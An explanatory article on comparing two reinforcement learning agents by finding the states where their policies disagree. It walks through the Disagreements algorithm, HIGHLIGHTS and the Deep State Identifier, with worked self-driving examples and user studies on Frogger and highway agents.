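# Comparing two reinforcement learning agents by showing where they disagree

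## What it means to compare two agents

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers train agents this way to play video games, drive cars and propose medical treatments. Two training runs for the same task often produce agents that act differently, and people who have to choose between them usually go by average score. A small group of researchers compares behaviour instead. They run two agents side by side, find the situations in which the agents would act differently, and show a person the few that matter most.

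Suppose a manufacturer has two self-driving cars, A and B, and scores every test trip for speed and safety. Car A stays behind slow lorries, arrives a little late, and scores 8 on each of 100 trips. Car B overtakes the lorries. It does so safely on 95 trips, scoring 9 on each. On the other 5 it cuts in too close, the driver behind has to brake hard, and it scores −11. Both cars average 8 points per trip.

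A buyer can't choose between the cars from their averages alone. From the full list of trip scores, the buyer could tell that B is less steady, but not what it did on its five bad trips. The buyer needs to see what each car does when it is behind the lorry. The developer needs to see this too, since B's overtaking may be a side effect of how somebody set up the rewards.

### States, policies and values

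Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. A state describes the world at one moment, such as a car travelling at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane with a lorry 30 metres ahead. The agent's actions might be staying in the lane, overtaking or braking. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action (this is what "Markov" means). For example, overtaking might lead to a clear left lane with probability 0.9 and into the path of a faster car with probability 0.1. The reward is the number the agent receives after an action, perhaps 1 point for each second at a good speed and −20 for a collision.

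A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. For example, π(behind the lorry) = overtake means that the car overtakes whenever it is behind the lorry. A trajectory is the sequence of states an agent passes through as it acts, such as behind the lorry, alongside it, then past it. The return is the total reward along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

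A Q-value is an agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Say a clean overtake leads to a return of 8 and a blocked one to −12. Then car B's Q-value for overtaking is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−12) = 6. Suppose its Q-values for staying and braking are 5 and 1. The state value is the highest of the three, 6, and an agent that always takes its highest-rated action will overtake. Textbooks define the state value slightly differently, as the expected return from a state under a given policy, but the two definitions agree if the agent always takes its highest-rated action and its Q-values are accurate.

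The same state can be worth different amounts under different policies. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) has an example of a state with three paths from it, whose returns are 5, 10 and −5. The state is worth 0.5 under one policy and 7.5 under another, because the two policies differ in how often they take each path.

Q-values can also differ because the agents learned from different rewards. Suppose car A learned from rewards that put the return from a blocked overtake at −32. Its Q-value for overtaking is then 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−32) = 4, below the 5 it assigns to staying, so it stays. Both cars calculate correctly, but their rewards penalize cutting in differently.

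### What an average score leaves out

An average return combines everything that happened on every run, so it can't show where two agents behaved differently. It also leaves out anything the score's designers did not count. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, give an example from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second driving plans in recorded traffic. They took plans that followed the correct lane and shifted them sideways so that the car drove against the direction of traffic, with the same speed profile. They kept 42 matched pairs in which both plans avoided at-fault collisions and stayed on the road. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres in the wrong direction. The mean difference in score was about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scoring formula gave driving direction a weight of zero.

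The researchers built these pairs on purpose, so they are evidence about the score and not about how often real planners drive the wrong way. A later version of the score penalises driving the wrong way. Ties also occur in plans that were not built to produce them. Zhu and colleagues examined the candidate plans that the planner DiffusionDrive v2 generated for 450 difficult scenes. In 274 of those scenes, several plans shared the top score but differed in how much the car's heading wobbled.

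In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) note that separate training runs can produce agents with similar returns but different behavior and weaknesses. They measure this difference by comparing two policies' action probabilities in each state and averaging over the states that such policies visit. Their training method reduced the difference by up to a factor of 100 across 18 simulated control tasks while maintaining performance. Much of the original difference therefore probably had little to do with how well the agents scored.

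This measure is useful to someone designing a training algorithm. It is less useful to a car buyer, because it is again a single number and gives little weight to a difference that appears only in states the agents rarely reach.

Using more measures helps somewhat, but someone then has to decide how much each one counts. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares twenty driving methods on Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark, and finds that comfort falls as the main driving score rises (a correlation of −0.73). The most comfortable method, with a comfort score of 51.51, was one of the worst drivers, while the best drivers had comfort scores near 20. The paper convincingly attributes this to a mismatch in the benchmark, which takes its comfort limits from ordinary human driving but consists of emergencies, where the right response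 is often to brake hard. The paper therefore drops comfort as a way of ranking drivers.

Even a well-built comfort measure would not settle which agent is better, because passengers differ. *StyleDrive* (2025) notes that a manoeuvre a conservative driver finds abrupt may be fine with an aggressive one, and tightens the comfort limits by 20% for conservative drivers. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) first checks a plan for safety and only then assesses how closely its style matches a target driver's. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, make the more general point that there is often no ground truth about which agent is superior, since some buyers want the safest possible car and others will give up a little safety for speed. Buyers therefore need to see what the cars do in order to choose between them.

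### Showing one agent at a time

People can compare two agents by watching them act, but most of what an agent does is dull (a car may spend an hour stuck in traffic), and viewers stop paying attention before anything happens. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) proposes an algorithm that cuts the footage down to a short video of the most important moments.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation and computes an importance score for every state the agent visits. It keeps a fixed number of clips, five in the experiments. When a new state scores higher than the least important one kept so far, it replaces that one. Each clip covers 40 consecutive states, including ten after the important one, to give viewers some context. A minimum gap between clips keeps them from overlapping. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state already in the collection, so that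 the video doesn't fill up with near-identical scenes.

The original importance score was the agent's best Q-value in a state minus its worst. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, changed this when they moved to a version of Pac-Man with nine actions instead of at most four. Some of the nine overlap, since "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect, and two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions. An agent that hardly ever tries an action learns little about it, so the worst Q-value could be arbitrarily low and mean nothing. They used this formula instead, and Amitai and Amir later adopted it as their baseline:

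I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

For car B behind the lorry, with Q-values of 6, 5 and 1, the importance is 6 − 5 = 1. If a pedestrian is in the road and the Q-values are 4 for braking, −6 for swerving and −20 for carrying on, the importance is 4 − (−6) = 10, so this state is chosen for the video well ahead of the one with the lorry. The formula can miss an important state when the two best actions are interchangeable. If their Q-values are accurate, the difference between them is close to zero, however much depends on taking one of them.

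The 2018 study tested whether such videos help people judge agents. Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which gave average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched videos of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose the one they would want to play for them. They earned a small bonus for choosing the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the run, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled participants when they compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best one took more risks early on. A second experiment, with 48 people, confirmed the advantage over random clips. For the two weaker agents, which were the hardest pair to compare, the odds of a correct choice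 were about four times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain HIGHLIGHTS.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. When they compared the middle agent with the best one in the first experiment, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short video do not know what it omits, which is a concern for any method that shows people only a few scenes.

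### Why two separate videos make a poor comparison

These agents differed in skill, so a clip of one getting caught by a ghost is informative by itself. Two competent agents are harder to compare because, as Amitai and Amir point out, both may assign the most importance to the same states and take the same, correct action in them. For example, behind the lorry, car B has Q-values of 6 for overtaking and 5 for staying, while car A has 4 and 5, so the importance is 1 for both. If both cars have the same Q-values for the pedestrian, that state has an importance of 10 for each, and both brake. The buyer then watches two videos of cars stopping for pedestrians and concludes that the cars are alike. The formula measures how much a choice matters by one agent's own estimates, regardless of whether another agent would choose differently.

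Even when the two videos look different, the difference is hard to interpret. If A's clips come from a wet motorway and B's from city junctions, viewers don't learn what B would have done on the motorway. The contrast might reflect how the cars drive, which roads they happened to take, or which states were selected using each car's Q-values. The last problem is worse with a badly trained agent, because poor Q-values may fail to identify the states a person would care about. Amir and Amir anticipated some of these problems in their 2018 paper, where they suggested that a summary of the states where the agents' actions differ might be more useful for comparing them. Four years later, Amitai and Amir developed an algorithm called Disagreements to produce such summaries.

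There is also a psychological argument for showing differences. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of his main findings is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. In his example, someone asks why a program labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle. Saying that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six answers the question better than a longer account of every factor the program used.

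In most work on explaining a single agent, the "something else" is an action the agent could have taken but did not. Here, as Amitai and Amir note, the contrast is between the decisions of two policies. We can therefore put car A behind the lorry and see what it does, instead of imagining what a more cautious car would do. Miller's finding is about explanations in general, though, so experiments are needed to establish whether people choose better between agents when they see a contrast.

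Few researchers describe their work as comparing two agents. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain and how. He lists 88 works that turn a policy into something people can read, such as a decision tree, and 29 that summarise a policy. He classes two of those 29 as policy comparison, the paper by Amitai and Amir and a 2021 paper by Gajcin, Nair and colleagues about agents with different preferences. This count is a little low. Under another heading, he lists six more works that compare an agent's run with an alternative sequence of actions. He also searched for words like "explainable" and "transparent", which engineers who test or verify control systems may never use. His selection stops at 2024, so it misses *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a study in which people gave feedback to an agent in a small grid world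 and then judged its updated policies.

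## The Disagreements algorithm: finding and ranking states where agents differ

Disagreements runs two trained agents in the same simulator, records where they would act differently, and makes a short video of the cases where the difference has the largest effect. Amitai and Amir call a state s a disagreement state if the two policies choose different actions in it, or π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s). For example, if car A stays behind the lorry and car B overtakes it, then "behind the lorry" is a disagreement state.

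Two agents can also take the same action in a state but value it differently. Suppose car A and a third car both stay behind the lorry, but A's Q-value for staying is 5 and the third car's is 50. Both cars take the same action, so this does not count as a disagreement. The algorithm uses the agents' values only afterwards, to rank the disagreements it has found.

Amitai and Amir compare the two agents only in states that come up during simulated runs. A program could compare their policies in every state of a small grid world, but a highway has far too many states because every combination of the vehicles' positions and speeds is a separate state.

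### Running the leader and querying the disagreer

One agent, the leader, steers the run. The other, the disagreer, follows along, and at every step the program looks up which action it would have taken. Each step goes like this:

1. The program gets both agents' actions for the current state.
2. If the actions match, the leader takes its action and the run moves on to the next state.
3. If the actions differ, the program stores the state and lets the disagreer act alone for h steps, recording each state it reaches.
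4. The program then restores the simulator to the stored state. The leader takes its own action from there, and the run continues as if the disagreer had never left.

The leader's path is the next h states of its ordinary run, so the leader does not need a separate run. The result is a pair of disagreement trajectories, one for each agent, that start from the same state. An agent's outcome is the last state on its path.

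Suppose agent A leads, h is 3, and the car comes up behind a lorry. A would stay behind it and B would overtake, so the program hands control to B for three steps. B moves into the left lane, draws level with the lorry and passes it. The program then puts the car back behind the lorry and returns control to A, which follows the lorry for three steps. In B's outcome the road ahead is open, while in A's the car is still behind the lorry.

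One step after the first disagreement, A is still behind the lorry and B would still overtake, so the program records a second disagreement with almost the same two paths. If A follows the lorry for 20 steps, the program records 20 of these disagreements, which is why the algorithm later needs rules against repetition.

The extra computing is modest. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) give the number of extra steps needed to branch off at every state as the length of the run times the length of each branch. Disagreements branches only where the agents' actions differ, so this product is the upper limit. For a run of 80 steps with branches of 10 steps, the limit is 800 extra steps, which the program has to compute only once, before anyone watches the video.

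The pseudo-code in the 2022 paper is the one to implement, because the inner loop in Amitai and Amir's 2021 version adds the original disagreement state to the disagreer's path at every step, instead of the state the disagreer has just reached.

### Why the agents swap roles

After completing all the runs with the first agent as leader, the program repeats the procedure with the roles reversed, because the leader determines which states the runs pass through.

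When agent A leads the simulation, the car spends its time behind lorries. B takes control for a few steps at a time, and the program records B's path during those steps without checking what A would do. It therefore never tests how A would behave in the left lane, halfway past a lorry, with a faster car closing in from behind. When B leads, the car is often in that position. If B holds its speed there and A would brake and drop back, the program records a disagreement that it could not have found with A leading.

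Amitai and Amir add that where the leader goes also conveys something about its preferences. If B's clips mostly start in the left lane, a viewer learns something about B even before the two cars separate. Swapping roles does not reveal disagreements in states that neither agent reaches during its runs, so the method can still miss rare differences.

### Putting two agents' values on one scale

The two sets of disagreements are usually far too large for a person to watch, so the algorithm gives each disagreement an importance score. The score uses both agents' Q-values, which are not directly comparable. An agent that learned from rewards in the hundreds will have Q-values in the hundreds, and would drown out an agent that learned from rewards between 0 and 1. Amitai and Amir therefore rescale each agent's Q-values to the range from 0 to 1:

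Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − lowest Q) / (highest Q − lowest Q)

The algorithm rescales each agent's Q-values using that agent's own lowest and highest Q-values over all states and actions. If car B's Q-values run from −20 to 10, its Q-value of 6 for overtaking the lorry becomes (6 + 20) / 30 = 0.87. Car A learned from harsher penalties, and its Q-values run from −40 to 10, so its Q-value of 5 for staying becomes (5 + 40) / 50 = 0.9.

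Each agent's value for a state is its highest rescaled Q-value there. The algorithm then adds the two agents' values:

V(s) = V_leader(s) + V_disagreer(s)

For the state behind the lorry, V is 0.87 + 0.9 = 1.77, out of a possible 2. The formula gives both agents' estimates the same weight because there is usually no independent measure of how good a state is.

A weakness of rescaling is that one extreme Q-value can squeeze all the others together. With a range from −40 to 10, car A's Q-values of 5 and −5 become 0.9 and 0.7. If A had a single Q-value of −990, those two values would become 0.995 and 0.985, and A's estimates would hardly affect the ranking. This could easily happen with the arbitrarily low Q-values that led Huber and colleagues to change the HIGHLIGHTS formula.

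### Scoring where the paths end

The simplest importance score would use only the disagreement state and measure how strongly each agent prefers its own action. Suppose agents A and B each drive a car behind a slow van in the middle lane, and A would overtake on the left and B on the right. A's rescaled Q-values are 0.9 for left and 0.3 for right, and B's are 0.2 for left and 0.8 for right. Each agent's Q-value for its own action is 0.6 higher than for the other's, so the total is 1.2 and the disagreement looks serious. But ten steps later, both cars are in the middle lane in front of the van, and it no longer matters which side they took.

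Amitai and Amir give overtaking on the left or the right as their reason for not scoring single states. The agents' Q-values are only estimates, and both agents may be wrong about how bad the other's action is. They therefore let the two paths play out and compare the outcomes:

importance = |V(end of leader's path) − V(end of disagreer's path)|

They call this last-state importance. In the example with the van, both paths end in the same state, so the score is 0.

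In the first version of their paper, Amitai and Amir also tried a single-state score that uses the agents' confidence in their actions, and scores that average or sum the state values along each path. Averaging counts differences that disappear by the end of the paths. Suppose the states on A's path have values of 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2, and those on B's path have values of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2. The averages are 1.2 and 0.96, so the disagreement scores 0.24, while the last-state score is 0. Summing gives the same ranking as averaging if all paths are equally long. Amitai and colleagues later wrote that comparing the last states had proved the most efficient of these methods.

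An average might still suit some buyers better. B's low values at the start could mean that it drove dangerously close to another car for two steps without crashing. The last-state score depends only on where the cars end up, so it leaves out this risk and the rewards the agents collect on the way. If one car drives fast for ten steps and the other slowly, but both then join the same traffic jam, the score can be close to zero even though the first car earned more reward.

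The number of steps, h, matters for the same reason. Amitai and colleagues found that too few steps leave no time for an action's effect to show, while more steps give later states more influence on the result. A car that changes lanes needs several steps to get past a lorry. After fifty steps, it has made so many other decisions that we can learn little about the lane change from its position.

A crash cuts a path short, and Amitai and Amir compare only paths of similar length. Standard Q-learning also never updates the Q-values of a state that ends the run, because the agent takes no action there. The network still outputs Q-values for a crashed car, but they may be meaningless. Anyone using the method to find dangerous driving should therefore set the value of a crash by hand.

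### Which disagreements come first and last

The last-state score is highest when both agents agree about which outcome is better. Suppose the leader gives its own outcome a value of 0.9 and the disagreer's outcome 0.2. The disagreer also prefers the leader's outcome, and gives the two 0.8 and 0.1. The score is

|(0.9 + 0.8) − (0.2 + 0.1)| = 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4

The disagreer has ended up in a state that is bad by its own estimate. It may have misjudged the effect of its action or had bad luck. If this happens often, the disagreer is probably the weaker agent, so the score suits someone who wants to know which of two agents is more competent.

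Now suppose each agent likes its own outcome and dislikes the other's. Car A gives 0.9 to following the lorry at a safe distance and 0.2 to being in the fast lane. Car B gives 0.2 to following the lorry and 0.9 to the fast lane. The score is

|(0.9 + 0.2) − (0.2 + 0.9)| = 1.1 − 1.1 = 0

The formula therefore ranks a disagreement that comes purely from different preferences last, together with disagreements that have no effect. This is a serious flaw for a buyer choosing between a cautious car and a fast one, because that buyer needs to see the lorry case. Real values will rarely cancel out exactly, but values that nearly cancel out still give a low score. The video has room for only a few clips, so it will leave out disagreements with low scores.

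One could easily change this by taking the difference between the two outcomes for each agent separately and then adding the results. The first example would then score |0.9 − 0.2| + |0.8 − 0.1| = 1.4, and the second |0.9 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.9| = 1.4. Both would appear in the video, but the score would no longer separate mistakes from differences in preference. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) collect disagreements with the same branching procedure, but then filter them for differences in preference.

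Neither formula helps if both agents are wrong in the same way. For example, if two cars learned from a score like NAVSIM's, which ignored driving direction, and only one ended up on the wrong side of the road, both might value the two outcomes about equally. The disagreement would then rank near the bottom of the list. A developer who suspects a gap in the rewards could rank the disagreements by something else, such as the distance to the nearest car or the direction of travel.

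Amitai and colleagues also adapted the algorithm to a single agent, calling this version COViz. At every state, COViz makes the agent take its second-best action once and then lets it follow its own policy, for seven steps in their highway experiments. It compares the end of this path with the end of the path the agent actually took, using the same last-state formula. Only one agent's values go into the score, so two agents' preferences can't cancel out. But COViz shows what the agent gave up by its own estimate, rather than what a different agent would have done.

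### From the ranking to a video

Amitai and Amir tested Disagreements in two simulators. In Frogger, a video game, a frog hops up, down, left or right to cross a busy road and then a river full of floating logs. In the highway simulator, a car drives through traffic and can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The highway has no destination, so agents can drive in different ways without any of them being the correct one. These were the settings:

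| Setting | Frogger | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs with each agent as leader | 10 | 10 |
| Clips in each video | 5 | 5 |
| States in each clip | 10 | 20 |
| Steps after the disagreement (h) | 5 | 10 |
| Most states that two clips may share | 3 | 5 |

A Frogger clip contains four states before the disagreement, the disagreement state and five states after it. Each pair of agents has two videos, one with each agent as leader, so a viewer sees ten clips in total.

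The five disagreements with the highest scores might all show the same lorry, so Amitai and Amir exclude several kinds of repetition. Two clips may not begin or end at the same state, and they may not share more than the number of states given in the table. The program also drops a clip if both agents are in the same state one step before the end, because they have come back together by then and any difference between their final states arose in the last step.

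These rules compare individual states, so they can't detect that two clips show the same habit. If B overtakes a lorry at the start of a run and another at the end, the two clips share no states and can both appear in the video. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which checks for similar scenes, would be more likely to drop one of them. Amitai and Amir list increasing the diversity between clips as future work.

The video shows both agents on the same screen, each outlined by a rectangle of a different colour. In an example from *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations* (Amitai, 2023), both cars start in the same place. The car in the red rectangle stays in the top lane, and the one in the black rectangle moves to the bottom lane. Following two agents at once is hard, so Amitai and Amir slowed down the Frogger videos. They also faded each clip in and out to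 show viewers where one ended and the next began.

### What the algorithm needs

The method needs a simulator that can save a state and return to it. Without one, a developer can still take recorded trips and check what the other car would have done at each moment. This gives a list of disagreement states, but it doesn't show the paths the disagreer would have taken, so the developer can't compare outcomes. A hospital comparing two treatment policies has the same problem, since it can't return a patient to an earlier state and try the other drug.

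A simulator with random events causes a milder problem. Suppose a fast car appears during B's excursion but not during A's. B has to brake, and the two outcomes differ for a reason unrelated to the policies. The published algorithm runs each excursion once, but the program could use the same random numbers for both paths, or repeat each excursion many times and average the scores.

The scoring also needs Q-values from both agents. Many reinforcement learning methods train a policy directly and never learn Q-values. The program can still find where such agents disagree, but it can't rank the disagreements with this formula. Some of these methods learn an estimate of how good each state is, which could replace the highest Q-value. A car company may also not want to give a buyer its car's internal estimates.

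Finally, Amitai and Amir make both agents always take the action with the highest Q-value. Otherwise, two identical agents could disagree by chance. For example, if two copies of a driving agent each overtake half the time and stay half the time, the first overtakes while the second stays with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the reverse is equally likely. They therefore disagree in half of all such states, although their policies are the same. For agents that choose at random, it makes more sense to compare action probabilities.

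The definition also assumes a short list of possible actions. If the agents choose a steering angle instead, one may turn the wheel by 2.1 degrees and the other by 2.2, and almost every state becomes a disagreement state. The last-state score would probably rank most of these near the bottom, but the program would have to run an excursion for each one first. Requiring a minimum difference between the two actions would avoid this.

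### Finding differences from video alone

In *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) present the Deep State Identifier, which needs only videos of agents and does not require a simulator, Q-values or the agents' actions. They designed it to find the moments that determine whether a run succeeds, then adapted it to find the moments that distinguish one policy from another.

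The system uses two neural networks to compare the policies. A classifier learns to tell from a whole video whether policy A or policy B produced it. A detector gives each frame a mask value between 0 and 1. The system multiplies each frame by its mask value, so a value of 1 leaves the frame unchanged and a value of 0 blanks it. The detector learns to keep the frames from which the classifier can recognise the policy and to blank out the rest.

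In the notation of the paper, s is the video, m is the list of mask values, y is the correct label (A or B), G is the classifier, and L(G(s), y) is the classifier's error on the video. Training the detector means minimising a weighted sum of three terms:

importance term = L(G(s × m), y)

compactness term = sum of all values in m

reverse term = −L(G(s × (1 − m)), y)

The importance term is small if the classifier still recognises the policy from the frames that the detector kept. The detector could achieve this by keeping every frame, so the compactness term penalises each frame it keeps. That penalty could lead the detector to discard useful frames. To discourage this, the reverse term inverts the mask, so that only the discarded frames remain, and rewards the detector if the classifier does badly on them. The three terms have weights of 1, 0.005 and 2.

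The pseudo-code in the appendix handles the reverse term a little differently. With two policies, the formula above is best satisfied when the classifier assigns high probability to the wrong policy on the discarded frames. The pseudo-code instead trains the detector so that the classifier's output on those frames is 0.5, favoring neither policy. This is the more sensible target, because frames that reliably point to the wrong policy still contain information about the right one.

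The two networks learn together. The classifier trains on complete videos, and the detector trains on the classifier's errors on masked ones. After training, the detector alone scores each frame of a new video.

Liu and colleagues measured how much each term contributes in the original task, where the first network predicts whether a run succeeds. The agent moves through a grid world with six rooms and a corridor. It must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a ball, and it sees only a small area around itself. The researchers marked the frames around opening a door or picking up the key as critical and computed an F1 score, which is high only if the detector finds most of the marked frames and flags few others. The score was 80.3% with all three terms, 76.1% without the compactness term and 69.0% with the importance term alone.

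They also checked whether the detector had kept the right information. In one version of the system, the first network was correct for 98.7% of complete videos and 98.4% of masked ones. With the mask reversed, its accuracy fell to 55.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes, so the frames the detector had rated low contained very little that the network could use.

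To compare policies, Liu and colleagues used the same grid world and about 1,200 videos of each policy. Policy A was optimal and took 32 steps on average. Policy B also reached the ball but took about 39 steps, because after picking up the key it always went into a wrong room first. The detector gave its highest scores to frames where B was inside the wrong room. Liu and colleagues present this as a visual example, and it is convincing. But B's detour was obvious and happened every time, so the test gives little evidence of how well the detector finds subtle or occasional differences.

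The Deep State Identifier also differs from Disagreements in that it finds frames that reveal which policy is acting, whether or not those frames matter. A safe overtake identifies car B just as well as a dangerous one, so the training objective doesn't rank the dangerous one higher. The classifier can also use cues that have nothing to do with driving. For example, if all of A's videos come from rainy days, the detector may learn to flag the rain.

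The output also doesn't show the two agents side by side. A viewer sees B in the wrong room, but not what A would have done at the door with the key. If a simulator is available, the detector could find candidate states, and Disagreements could run both agents from them.

A detector trained on some policies may not work for others. Liu and colleagues tested this in the video game Pong, again with a detector that looked for the frames that decide the result. They disrupted an agent's actions in the 30 states the detector rated highest and measured how far the agent's win rate fell. It fell by 78 points for the agent whose videos they had used in training, but by only 31 points for agents trained from other random seeds, less than the 63 points from disrupting 30 states at random. When they trained the detector on videos of ten different policies, the drop for new agents rose to 85 points.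 A developer with a new pair of agents will therefore probably need to record new videos and retrain the detector, but can use Disagreements as soon as both agents run in the simulator.

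## Tests with people: Frogger and highway agents

Amitai and Amir tested their algorithm in two experiments. In the first, people watched videos of two Frogger agents and chose the better player. In the second, people watched videos of two highway agents and judged how the agents' driving differed. Both experiments compared Disagreements videos with HIGHLIGHTS videos, which show each agent separately. Disagreements clearly helped people in the Frogger experiment, but the highway results were mixed.

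### Choosing the better Frogger player

The Frogger experiment used three agents:

| Agent | Training games | Handicap | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,000 | None | 110,000 |
| Limited vision | 2,000 | Notices oncoming cars less well | 55,000 |
| Mid-range | 1,000 | Half the training | 50,000 |

All three agents could play reasonably well. Amitai and Amir wanted harder comparisons because they had already found in a separate trial that HIGHLIGHTS works for Frogger agents that differ greatly in skill. The expert's lead is large, but each average score comes from ten games, which may be too few to show that the limited-vision agent is better than the mid-range one.

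The 74 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They earned $3, plus 10 cents for each correct choice. After they learned the rules of Frogger and passed a short quiz, each was randomly assigned to one kind of video. Everyone compared all three pairs of agents, in random order, and nobody knew that the same agents came up more than once. Participants could pause and replay the videos. They then chose the better player, explained their choice in writing and rated their confidence.

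The Disagreements group chose correctly more often for every pair. Amitai and Amir gave the effect sizes in the 2021 version of their paper:

| Pair | Effect size (r) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and limited vision | 0.488 | 0.000016 |
| Expert and mid-range | 0.486 | 0.000017 |
| Limited vision and mid-range | 0.244 | 0.018 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of video were equally good. (The paper prints the first two as 1.6⁻⁵ and 1.7⁻⁵, which must be slips for 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.) To calculate r, we imagine drawing one person at random from each group. It is the probability that only the person from the Disagreements group is right, minus the probability that only the person from the HIGHLIGHTS group is. If a fraction a of the Disagreements group and a fraction b of the HIGHLIGHTS group answer correctly, then

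r = a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b

So r is the gap between the two success rates, which was about 49 percentage points for each pair with the expert and 24 points for the third pair. Amitai and Amir show the success rates in a bar chart, but the gaps also limit how high the lower rate could be. Since the Disagreements group can't have been right more than 100% of the time, the HIGHLIGHTS group was right at most about 51% of the time when the expert was in the pair. Guessing would have done at least about as well, even though the expert scored about twice as much as either opponent.

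Participants' written comments suggest a reason. Some thought the expert was indecisive, and one wrote that the mid-range agent "seems to have a plan and is going with it". Amitai and Amir suspect this impression came from a single clip in the expert's HIGHLIGHTS video, in which the frog leaps between logs and appears indecisive. A viewer can't tell whether the frog was waiting for a safe way across or wasting time, because the video doesn't show what the other agent would have done on the same logs. If it had shown the mid-range agent jumping straight ahead from there and drowning, the expert's hopping would have looked sensible.

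The log clip probably counted against the expert in both of its comparisons, since HIGHLIGHTS selects the same clips for an agent whichever agent it is compared with. The comparison between the two weaker agents did not include this clip, and the gain from Disagreements was half as large. This smaller gain may be a better estimate of how much Disagreements usually helps, although these two agents were also the closest in skill.

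Everyone in a group watched the same videos of each pair, so the low p-values are good evidence that other people would respond to these videos in the same way. They are much weaker evidence of how people would respond to new videos of the same agents, which might not include the log clip, or to videos of other agents. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many sets of clips and many pairs of agents to find out.

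### Telling highway agents apart

The three highway agents differed in their rewards. Amitai and Amir trained each of them for 2,000 runs and rewarded all three for avoiding collisions. They then added a different reward for each agent:

- Clear Lane earned more for driving fast and for keeping its distance from the vehicle in front.
- Social Distance earned more for staying far away from the nearest few vehicles on all sides.
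- Fast Right earned more for driving fast and for using the rightmost lane, which is at the bottom of the screen.

Participants answered two questions about each pair of agents, such as which agent showed a certain trait more strongly, and did not have to choose the best driver. Amitai and Amir took the correct answers from the rewards. They used only two pairs, Fast Right with Social Distance and Clear Lane with Fast Right, because Clear Lane and Social Distance both learned to keep their distance and would have been hard to tell apart. The 45 participants saw both kinds of video in random order, so they could also say which kind they preferred.

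For Fast Right and Social Distance, participants answered correctly more often with Disagreements (p = 0.014). Most of this gain came from one question that participants did badly on with HIGHLIGHTS. By coincidence, every clip in the HIGHLIGHTS video of Social Distance showed the agent in the bottom lane, so viewers could easily mistake it for the agent that had learned to keep right. With other clips, the gain might have been much smaller.

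For Clear Lane and Fast Right, participants did worse with Disagreements on one question, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.187). The Disagreements clips showed both agents in the same situation, but they were misleading because that situation was unusual. Clear Lane happened to have no vehicles in its lane, so it drove faster than Fast Right and seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance.

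The experiment doesn't establish Amitai and Amir's conclusion that Disagreements is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task. With a p-value of 0.187, the data are compatible with no difference, but also with Disagreements being worse for this pair. Ruling that out would take more participants and, above all, more clips.

The experiment also marks answers in a questionable way. An agent may not learn to do what its developers rewarded. If Clear Lane drives faster than Fast Right in most traffic, a participant who notices this has understood the agents, whatever their rewards were. Amitai and Amir could have measured each agent's average speed, lane and distance from other vehicles over many runs, and marked the answers against those figures.

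The weaker result on the highway may also be related to the last-state score, which can give a low rank to differences in preference, which the highway participants had to identify.

In both experiments, participants' confidence in their choices and satisfaction with the videos were about the same for the two methods, even though people in the Frogger experiment chose far more accurately with Disagreements. Most of the highway participants said that both kinds of video were equally beneficial. Among the rest, more people found Disagreements helpful and free of irrelevant material, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasant to watch.

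### What made the Frogger videos better?

Disagreements differs from HIGHLIGHTS in two main ways. It selects states in which the agents choose different actions, and it shows both agents on one screen. Amitai and Amir changed both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. An experiment that separated them would need four groups:

| How the states are selected | One agent per video | Both agents on one screen |
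|---|---|---|
| By importance to one agent | HIGHLIGHTS group | No such group |
| By disagreement | No such group | Disagreements group |

The group missing from the top row would watch the expert hop between the logs while the mid-range agent, starting from the same log, did something else. If this group did as well as the Disagreements group, showing both agents on a shared screen would be enough to produce that result. The group might do worse, because the screen would show two frogs moving together whenever both agents chose the same action.

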